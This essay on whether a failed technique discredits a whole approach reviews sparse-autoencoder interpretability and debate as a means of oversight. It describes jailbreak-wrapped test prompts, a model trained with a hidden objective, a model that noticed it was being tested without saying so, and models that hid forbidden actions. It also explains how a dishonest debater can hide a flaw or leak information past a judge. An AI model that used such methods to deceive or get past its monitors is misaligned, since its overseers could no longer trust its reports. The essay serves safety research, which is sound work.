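When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (3,584 numbers in Google's Gemma 2 9B). Researchers first tried to interpret single neurons, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network has more concepts to store than neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a pattern spread over many numbers, and these patterns overlap.

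Two numbers can hold three concepts in this way if the directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), evenly spaced around a circle. To read out a concept, we multiply the activation by its direction, number by number, add up the products and treat a negative total as zero. If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so we read out only the first. If the first two are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so we read out the right two concepts at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel to (0, 0) and we read out none. The scheme therefore works only when few concepts are present at once.

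A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a common form of it:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation and z is a much longer list of features. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative entries to zero. The second line computes x̂, an approximation of x, from the few features that remain. Training adjusts the weights W and the biases b to make the squared difference between x̂ and x small, without anyone specifying which concepts the features should represent.

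Researchers then have to find out what each feature means. Usually they show another language model some texts that activate the feature strongly and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. They can test the proposed label on new texts. Early work found features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer.

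### The test at Google DeepMind

These examples were striking, but nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so nobody could check how much an autoencoder had missed. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had worked extensively on the method, tested it on the practical task of detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025.

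The competitor was a linear probe, which is almost a single-layer perceptron, except that its features come from a large trained network. The team also built probes that used only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected these to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts is less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

There were 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the test on unfamiliar material. Some harmful prompts were wrapped in jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. Other prompts only looked harmful, because they contained a dangerous request but had an added instruction, for instance to count the words in the request instead of carrying it out. The unfamiliar set had different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions.

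The score was the probability that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and validation and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. No single autoencoder feature fit even the training prompts well. Probes with about 20 features did well on the training prompts and on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set, where the team had expected them to be better. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

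Part of the failure came from information lost when the autoencoders rebuilt the activations. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activation x̂ instead of the original x, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. This loss doesn't fully explain the failure, and Smith and colleagues offered several other explanations that they couldn't distinguish between. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do poorly. The autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or they may have represented accidental patterns just as clearly as real ones.

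The method did have one success, which was exposing a flaw in the data. Early on, a feature that seemed to detect question marks separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very well, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and similar flaws, which presumably helped the linear probe as well, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and said that the field had probably invested too much in them. They didn't treat any single bad result as strong evidence, since the task might have been a poor fit. But they argued that a big step forward should produce clear wins somewhere, and that these were hard to find. They kept the autoencoders to explore puzzling behaviour, and said outright that they weren't calling the method useless. They also admitted that it is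 very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

### 113 more tasks

A poor result on one task could have been bad luck. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They picked the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, once from five ordinary methods and once from those five plus probes on autoencoder features. Picking the method on the test data would have been misleading, because with enough autoencoders to try, one would look good by chance.

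With plenty of balanced data, the imaginary practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This was not very surprising, since an ordinary method can extract the relevant information from the original activation when it has enough examples. The researchers then made the tasks harder. They cut the number of training examples to as few as two, made one answer far rarer than the other, and mislabelled up to half of the training examples. The autoencoders did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test material differed from the training material, for example because it was in another language, the autoencoder probes generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear probe.

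In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers called these results "substantially more negative" than those they had published a few months before. They also questioned how the field measured progress, since newer autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately but didn't seem to be more useful as a result. Kantamneni and colleagues limited their conclusion to current autoencoders and said they couldn't rule out benefits on other tasks.

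### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues replied that in all the bad results, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and used the tool to detect it or to make a model express it. Both tasks have good alternatives. A rebuilt activation can't contain more information about a concept than the original did, so a detector that works from the original has an advantage. The easiest way to make a chatbot talk about a particular subject, such as a bridge, is to ask it to.

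They argued that autoencoders are better at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. In one study, researchers picked out the autoencoder features that predicted clicks on headlines and turned them into hypotheses about why people click. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods did, and human raters found them more helpful. In another study, a model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before it began the next line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further experiments confirmed it. An autoencoder's mistakes matter less in this kind of work, because researchers can test a hypothesis without the autoencoder.

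The distinction fits DeepMind's experience well, since the team failed to detect a known concept but discovered an unknown flaw in their data. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had also found flaws in datasets with autoencoders, and then found the same flaws by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. So discovery doesn't always require an autoencoder either. Peng and his colleagues also proposed the distinction after most of the results were in, and they acknowledged that results for known concepts are improving too. Their case would be stronger if the distinction predicted which future experiments would succeed.

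Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25*, a team that could only send the model prompts failed. In a later comparison of eight techniques, analyzing the training data and analyzing autoencoder features worked best. But the researchers making that comparison already knew the objective, and the way the model had learned it probably made it easier to find than a real hidden objective would be.

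Sparse autoencoders can also mislead researchers who use them for discovery. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that these and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence by itself, and researchers need to check whether a random network would produce equally readable ones. This objection applies to much of interpretability, but Méloux and colleagues propose using better statistics rather than moving to a different field.

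### What the laboratories gave up

By the end of 2025, DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to recover everything a network computes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's new approach, which was to start from safety problems and use whatever methods worked. This went further than the March results, which concerned one method of reverse-engineering, but it was still a decision about how to do interpretability.

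Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's old agenda as fully understanding a network's mechanisms by breaking it down into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Sparse autoencoders were one way to get the components. Full understanding is no longer the team's main focus. It still looks inside models, but now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for bad intentions they don't express and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

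A complete account of a model had proved difficult, but Lindsey also gave reasons for the change of direction that were unrelated to failure. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning catches less. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what they had been "thinking". The whole change of direction shouldn't count as evidence against the old agenda, since a team may also leave a promising long-term project for more urgent work.

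One idea behind the sparse autoencoder survived in a later method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A sparse autoencoder also converts an activation into a readable form and then rebuilds it, but it uses a list of features instead of ordinary text. Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, had earlier tested sparse autoencoders on 113 tasks, with poor results. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the new method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training rewards the descriptions only for helping to rebuild the activation, not for being true, so the researchers checked their findings by other means. Anthropic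 now bases some of its working monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire and helped pioneer the study of single neurons, thinks the field went wrong earlier. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames the unreadable neurons of the early work on weak tools and on the design of one image model, InceptionV1. Hardly any neurons in that model's last layer had made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them did. In preliminary checks of a language model, Qwen3-32B, only about 2 to 4 per cent of what the neurons did remained unexplained. If Cammarata is right, researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to solve a problem that mostly did not exist.

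This would be the closest parallel to the perceptron story in alignment research. Researchers couldn't read the neurons of particular networks with the tools they had, and many took this as a fact about neural networks in general. But the essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job for a neuron. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, mentions two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of the best models' inner workings at less than 0.01 per cent.

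Within weeks, Shone and Dunlap (2026) ran a practical test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, using single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Exploring a model through its neurons may well take fewer resources than using a trained autoencoder, but a simple trained classifier is still usually better for detecting something already known.

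### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is a method for scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two copies of a model give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them was more truthful and useful. Training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. For example, if one debater recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can point out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that there is an express service. The judge doesn't need to have thought of either point beforehand.

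In theory, debate could let a judge settle questions far beyond what the judge can check alone. Suppose an argument has about a million steps, and each claim rests on two smaller ones. A debater who disagrees with a claim says which of the two is wrong, and the debate moves down to that one. After 20 rounds they reach a single step, which the judge can check. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can always lead the judge to it. Irving and his colleagues described this using complexity theory. A judge with modest computing power can check a short written proof, which covers the class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that theorists believe is much larger and that includes working out who wins many board games.

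They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

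OpenAI then tested debate with people in both roles, mostly on physics problems. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported the results in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020). They had fixed several weaknesses in the rules, such as one that let debaters shift the meaning of their earlier claims. But they had no fix for a dishonest debater who builds a long argument with a mistake in it, without knowing where the mistake is.

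For example, quick tests can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, which can be vastly harder to find. Suppose a dishonest debater says that such a number is prime because none of a million separate ranges contains a factor. The honest debater has run a quick test, which the judge doesn't understand, and knows that at least one of the million claims is false. But the honest debater can't say which, and a random guess will almost certainly be wrong. Questioning the dishonest debater doesn't help, because that debater doesn't know either.

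If the judge rejects any long argument that the other side says contains a mistake it can't find, a dishonest debater could defeat every long argument, including the correct ones, by making that claim. The 2018 theory avoided this problem by assuming perfect debaters, who can always find the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate had an important limit, and that a related method called iterated amplification probably shared it. They had hoped that debate could verify any claim supported by a long argument whose individual steps people can check. They now thought it might be safe only for arguments short enough to search for a mistake, or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many mistakes. That would still include arguments too long for a person to check unaided. They didn't conclude that debate was useless, or that people can't supervise systems more capable than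 themselves. Christiano later worked on how to elicit a model's knowledge, and Irving kept working on debate.

### The protocol of 2025

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a revised set of rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The two debaters now have different jobs. In outline:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks the argument for the answer into smaller claims.
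2. The estimator gives a probability that each of these claims is true.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim in the same way, until it reaches one that the judge can check.

The estimator never has to find the mistake. In the prime number example, it can give each of the million claims a probability of 0.999999, which is consistent with one of them being false. To win, the dishonest prover would have to identify a claim where this estimate is clearly wrong, but it doesn't know where the factor is either. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues proved that an honest debater can win under these rules with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

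The proof requires stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the answer. Suppose the number really is prime and the estimator again gives 0.999999 for every range. If the claims were independent, the chance that all million are true would be only 37 per cent. The honest prover is right that each estimate is too low, but only by one part in a million, and the judge would have to check about a million claims to notice. A conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence can be stable, because it still holds if a few of them are slightly weaker than they seemed. A long argument in which every step must hold is not stable, and neither is parity, where a mistake about a single point reverses the answer.

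The new rules therefore recover only part of what Barnes and Christiano had lost. The proof covers roughly the kind of robust argument that the two already thought might be safe in 2020. The guarantee also depends on judges being reliable about the smallest claims and on training producing debaters who play well.

Experiments have tested much simpler forms of debate. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short written debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues got better results with longer debates between skilled people. Judges who couldn't see the text chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they had a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges reached 88 per cent, compared with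 60 per cent when they had no help. These are good results, but the debaters' main advantage was that they could read the text and quote from it. The judges could check those quotations, so they didn't have to assess an argument with a million steps. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried tasks in which the debaters had no extra text to read, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

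None of these experiments tests the 2025 rules on the questions where people would most need them, such as whether a large program written by an AI contains a deliberate weakness. It is also unclear how many such questions have stable arguments. A single flaw can make a program dangerous, so checking a program looks more like the prime number example than like weighing evidence. In *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025), Marie Buhl, Irving and two colleagues write that before relying on debate, developers would have to show that the model is good at the game, that being good at it means being mostly honest, and that this honesty lasts once people are using the model. Even then, they would rely on debate only where an occasional wrong answer does little harm.

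## When does the failure of one technique count against the whole approach?

Experiments and proofs usually concern a technique, a specific method with its parts fixed. An approach is the whole family of methods that share its central idea, including those nobody has tried yet. A verdict on the approach therefore needs a further argument that the other methods would fail for the same reason. Five questions help to check such an argument, and for the 1969 book the answers are short:

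- *Which methods does the failure cover?* Perceptrons with one layer of trained weights, whose features each see only part of the retina. Minsky and Papert themselves wrote that there was "little to say about all perceptrons in general".
- *Which fixed part produced it?* The machine adds up its limited features once and compares the total with a threshold.
- *Does anyone know a repair, and if not, has anyone shown that none can exist?* A second layer was a known repair for what the machine could represent. Nobody knew an efficient way to train it, and nobody had shown that there was none.
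- *Is the general claim a theorem, an extrapolation or a judgment?* It was a theorem for one layer. For several layers it was mostly a judgment, which the book called intuitive.
- *What finding would reverse it?* A good way to train several layers, which backpropagation later provided.

Anyone who read the book to the end in 1970 could have given most of these answers. The answers would have shown only that it was still an open question whether multilayer networks would succeed.

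### The same questions for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have done badly on several kinds of task. Besides their own test on harmful prompts, Smith and colleagues pointed to disappointing results from other groups that had tried to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. But all of this work used current autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues limited their conclusion to those. None of the results covers interpretability in general.

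Identifying which fixed part is to blame is harder. Training rewards an autoencoder for rebuilding a model's activations from a few features, and the features that do this best aren't always the concepts the model uses. A known defect called feature absorption is an example. Suppose one feature stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Because training favors using fewer features, it tends to fold the information about the first letter into the "short" feature. The general feature then stays off for "short", and a detector built on it misses that word.

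Matryoshka autoencoders at least partly repair this defect. They learn nested sets of features, so that the smallest set has to work passably without the others. Smith and colleagues called this a fairly incremental change that had made substantial progress on absorption. But they also doubted whether a model has a single true set of concepts to find. If it doesn't, no change to the training can achieve the original aim, although an imperfect set of features could still be useful.

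They extrapolated from experiments to the general claim that sparse autoencoders probably won't transform interpretability soon and may never. They also said they might return to the method if they saw significant progress on its main problems, or a research direction that looked both important and tractable.

Others kept working on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool and presented a new "turn-averaged" variant. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had said that researchers learned a great deal from such tools, but that their outputs were still complex. Natural language autoencoders replace the list of features with text but keep the approach.

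In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described work on models that notice they are being tested, and dismissed the field's older ambition of near-complete understanding as basically useless. The method that had worked was subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another. A listener who heard only the dismissal could easily take it as a verdict on all of interpretability, but the method that worked also looks inside the model.

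### The same questions for debate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano thought that the negative result on debate probably applied to any method that trusts a very long argument after checking only a few of its steps, including iterated amplification. The requirement that an honest debater point to the mistake in a dishonest argument stayed fixed. They found that a dishonest debater could apparently build an argument with an untraceable mistake for every physics question they had been studying. The debater keeps adding claims that sound natural and would support the answer, but that have only about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.

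Part of Barnes and Christiano's conclusion was a judgment. They had no fix, and they believed that many important decisions could not rest on arguments short or robust enough to check. Another part was firmer, because the original PSPACE proof assumes perfect debaters. For debaters with realistic limits, they thought the judge could trust only conclusions that the debaters themselves had the resources to verify. The proof was correct, but optimistic researchers had read too much into it, hoping to apply it where debaters weren't perfect.

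They said researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find mistakes, or find reasons to trust what a model has learned without checking it by debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) partly repaired debate by letting the opponent answer with probabilities, but the repair covers a true answer only if the argument for it is stable. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority verdict is stable enough to survive even if nearly a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless.

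This condition makes the method less useful but no less safe. The rules reject some true answers, but under the proof's other assumptions, an honest opponent can still defeat a false argument that isn't stable. A proof that a method works should be checked as carefully as a proof that it doesn't. The main theorem in an earlier version of this repair was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities (the chance of one claim given others) instead of the overall probability of each claim. Three researchers who are listed as authors on the July 2026 version found and fixed the error.

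Other limits have appeared since. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied a form of debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any that are inaccurate. The reporting side can still win if its inaccuracies are very small, so it could report slightly high numbers if some unrelated fact is true and slightly low ones if it is false. Each report reveals almost nothing about the fact, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

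The judge may then reach the right verdict while the debater uses the exchange for another purpose. This can happen because the reward, a fixed part of the approach, depends only on the verdict. Holland and colleagues proposed checking for discrepancies that persist over several rounds. That leaves the debater less room to do this, but it gives the judge more work and doesn't guarantee that nothing leaks.

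### Three decisions behind the word "failed"

When people say a technique has failed, they may mean that nobody should rely on it, that it isn't worth funding for now, or that the whole approach is hopeless. These claims require very different evidence.

Whether to keep working on something depends on what else one could do. As an illustration, suppose a research group is planning its next five years. Its current approach has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding eventually, but only a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in that time. Success within the five years would be worth 100 units, so staying is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. A neighbouring field offers a 70 per cent chance of a result worth 30 units, so moving is worth 0.7 × 30 = 21. The group should move, even though it expects its current approach to succeed eventually. Staying would be better only if the chance of success within five years were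 above 21 per cent.

The groups that left neural networks in the mid-1960s were in roughly this position. Widrow had adaptive filters that worked, and Rosen's group at SRI could get funding for a robot. Backpropagation didn't show good results on small problems until about twenty years later. That later success doesn't make their decisions wrong, and leaving didn't commit them to saying that the problem was insoluble.

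A funder responsible for the whole field must also count the delay to later success if the last group leaves. Suppose that its departure would delay any later success by ten years, and that each year of delay loses 3 units. In the example, there is a 50 per cent chance that success comes after the first five years. The expected loss from the delay is 0.5 × 10 × 3 = 15 units, which is more than the 11 units gained by moving the group. The funder can therefore be right to pay one group to stay, even if each group is right to leave. ARPA did nearly the opposite in the 1960s by favouring a few centres.

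Alignment research also has a deadline. A method that takes twenty years to develop may come too late for the systems it was supposed to make safe. A laboratory can therefore stop work on a promising method for lack of time, without having found any evidence against it.

Deciding whether to rely on a technique is different because a mistake can do so much harm. Relying on a monitor means, for example, releasing a model because the monitor found no sign of deception. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this brings a benefit of 10 units if the monitor works and a loss of 1,000 if it doesn't. Relying on it is worthwhile only if the chance that it works is more than 1,000/1,010, or about 99 per cent. One careful test with a bad result could easily bring the estimate below that, but it might hardly change the chance that somebody will build a good monitor of the same general kind.

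Papert's essay, on Daily Papert, contrasts two attitudes to a new kind of network. The romantic attitude is to assume that it is free of the old faults until somebody proves otherwise, while the rigorous attitude is to treat those faults as possible until somebody rules them out. Anyone about to rely on a safety technique should take the rigorous attitude. A researcher choosing what to explore can be more romantic, and Papert accepted that many serious projects would never have started if their pioneers could discuss only what they could prove.

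A technique can stay in use after people stop relying on it. A monitor that catches some bad behaviour is worth running as long as nobody treats a lack of alerts as proof of safety. The decision to stop relying on a technique is also easy to reverse if the next version passes its tests.

Declaring a whole approach hopeless is much harder to reverse than rejecting one technique. The claim covers methods nobody has tried, and it reaches students and officials who can't check it. If it is wrong, the mistake may last a long time, because the people who might have discovered it have moved on to other work. The loss could be especially serious in alignment, where there are few ideas for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

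Expert intuition isn't enough to show that a whole approach is hopeless. Papert recalled that he and Minsky had worked on perceptrons for years before they set out to prove the machines' limits. Even so, it sometimes took them years more to prove one of their conjectures or find a serious flaw in it, and perceptrons were among the simplest machines in the field. A claim of hopelessness needs either a proof that covers the whole class or a long record of varied attempts that all failed for the same known reason. Smith and colleagues didn't claim that sparse autoencoders were hopeless, and wrote that they weren't committing to giving up on them.

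### What a famous recovery cannot show

The history of perceptrons is a biased precedent for anyone whose method has just failed, because people remember it as a result of neural networks' eventual success. Suppose that experts write off 100 approaches and five later recover. If people remember all five but only two of the other 95, the recovery rate among remembered cases is 71 per cent, while the true rate is 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody can work out the real ones from the history of perceptrons. To estimate them, somebody would have to list approaches that experts had written off by a certain date, without knowing what became of them, and then follow them all up.

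Papert's own example has the same weakness. He wrote that it was hard to respect the critics who complained that the Wright brothers' short hop on a beach didn't prove useful air transport was feasible. But the critics were right, since one short flight proved very little about carrying passengers across an ocean. They look foolish because aeroplanes succeeded. Other critics presumably said the same about flying machines that led nowhere, but people don't tell stories about those critics.

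Supporters of any failing method can also use the precedent as an excuse, by saying that people once wrote off neural networks too. They can say this whether or not the method's fault can be fixed, so it doesn't help to tell the two cases apart. It is more useful to ask them which part they would change and what result would persuade them to stop. If they can answer neither question, they have little to offer except the precedent. In 1985 Rumelhart's group could answer the first question specifically, because they had replaced the all-or-nothing unit with a smooth one.

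Two impossibility arguments from outside AI make a better comparison, because only one of them ended the approach it addressed. They also can't show how often approaches recover, but they help to show what a proof must establish to rule out an approach.

### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped that particles had further properties, called hidden variables, that determined each result in advance. In a 1932 book, the mathematician John von Neumann gave a proof that many people thought ruled out hidden variables.

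Von Neumann's proof assumes that the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even when no experiment can measure both quantities at once. This is true in quantum mechanics, but von Neumann also required it of each hypothetical state in which hidden variables fix every result. In such a state, each quantity has only one possible result, which is also its average, so the result for the sum would have to equal the sum of the two results.

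The spin of an electron shows that no state with fixed results can satisfy the premise that the result for a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their individual results. In suitable units, measuring the spin in the x direction gives 1 or −1, and so does measuring it in the y direction. The quantity that quantum mechanics treats as the sum of the two requires a separate measurement along the diagonal, which gives √2 or −√2. Adding the x and y results can give only 2, 0 or −2.

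Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, objected that there was no reason to impose the premise on each hidden state. Hidden variables only have to reproduce the quantum averages after we average over the hidden states. Suppose there are two equally common states:

| Hidden state | x | y | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | √2 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −√2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

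The results don't add together in either state, but the averages do. Bell gave a complete scheme of this kind for a single spin. He concluded that von Neumann's formal proof "does not justify his informal conclusion" that quantum mechanics would have to be false for hidden variables to exist. The physicist David Bohm had already published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952.

The German philosopher and physicist Grete Hermann had made the same objection in 1935, but it attracted little attention and Bell didn't know of it. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, separate von Neumann's argument into four assumptions. They conclude, as Hermann and Bell did, that a hidden-variable theory can drop the assumption about sums for its hidden states without contradicting the established results of quantum mechanics.

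Dieks (2018) disputes this history in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, arguing that von Neumann claimed to exclude only those hidden variables that fit the mathematical framework of quantum mechanics. In this account, Hermann and Bell misunderstood the proof, while leading physicists of the 1950s knew quite well what it showed. Dieks adds that the clearest rhetorical use of the proof came from opponents of the standard interpretation, who used its supposed foolishness to discredit the other side. Mermin and Schack reject this reading of the proof, but both sides agree that the theorem leaves room for some hidden-variable theories. The disagreement is also a reason for caution about the perceptron story, since accounts of how everyone misread a proof can themselves be exaggerated.

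Von Neumann's question eventually led to a real limit on hidden-variable theories. Bell went on to a stronger argument, based on a theorem of Andrew Gleason, that applies the rule about sums only to quantities that an experiment can measure together. But this argument still assumes that the result of a measurement doesn't depend on what else is measured at the same time. Bell wrote that the danger was "not in the explicit but in the implicit assumptions". A hidden-variable theory can escape the argument by giving up that assumption, and for most systems it has to.

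### Gödel and Hilbert's programme

In 1921 the mathematician David Hilbert proposed to settle the foundations of mathematics in two steps. Mathematicians would first write classical mathematics as a formal system, with explicit axioms and rules. They would then prove that the system was consistent, meaning it could never produce a contradiction. That proof had to be "finitary", using only simple reasoning about finite objects such as strings of symbols.

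Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* describes a method, favoured by Hilbert's group, that replaces the abstract terms in a proof with actual numbers and corrects the choices that turn out wrong. It worked in simple cases, but when Hilbert's student Wilhelm Ackermann used it in a 1924 consistency proof for a larger system, the proof contained an error. Von Neumann corrected the proof for a system without mathematical induction, a basic way of proving things about all whole numbers. At that point, a sceptic could only have said that a particular technique hadn't yet worked.

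In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved his second incompleteness theorem. According to *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024), it shows that no consistent formal theory can prove its own consistency if it includes elementary arithmetic and has a definite procedure for checking whether something is a proof. Gödel represented strings of symbols as numbers, so a theory that includes arithmetic can also reason about proofs. If finitary reasoning is just a part of what such a theory can do, then finitary reasoning can't prove the theory consistent either.

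The obvious repair, adding the missing statement "this theory is consistent" as a new axiom, fails because the enlarged theory meets the same conditions and so can't prove its own consistency. The same thing happens however many times one repeats the step.

Even Gödel's theorem does not by itself prove that Hilbert's programme cannot be carried out. Hilbert never defined "finitary" exactly, so somebody has to judge that all finitary reasoning fits inside the theories in question. *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* says that people widely, though not universally, accept that the programme cannot be carried out. The theorem also did not rule out the aim of understanding proofs mathematically. *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* (2021) stresses that the programme was a specific approach to proving consistency and that it left a legacy. Zach traces much of modern logic to it, including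 the study of proofs as mathematical objects, and notes that Gödel found his theorems while trying to prove the consistency of analysis, one of the programme's goals.

The two cases differ in whether the approach could still achieve its aim after dropping a premise. A hidden-variable theory could drop von Neumann's rule about sums for individual states and still explain the quantum averages, as its supporters wanted. Hilbert's programme needed all of Gödel's conditions. Without arithmetic, it would no longer cover classical mathematics. Without checkable proofs, it would lack the kind of formal system Hilbert wanted. It also needed consistency, because Hilbert was trying to rule out inconsistent theories.

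By this standard, the 1969 theorems resemble von Neumann's. Connectionists could drop the restriction to one trained layer and keep their central idea, though they lost the guarantee that learning would succeed. Interpretability researchers can likewise drop a fixed list of features and still look inside models. Debate is a harder case, because the known repair excludes arguments that depend on every step being right, and those may be the only arguments available for some of the questions people most need to settle.
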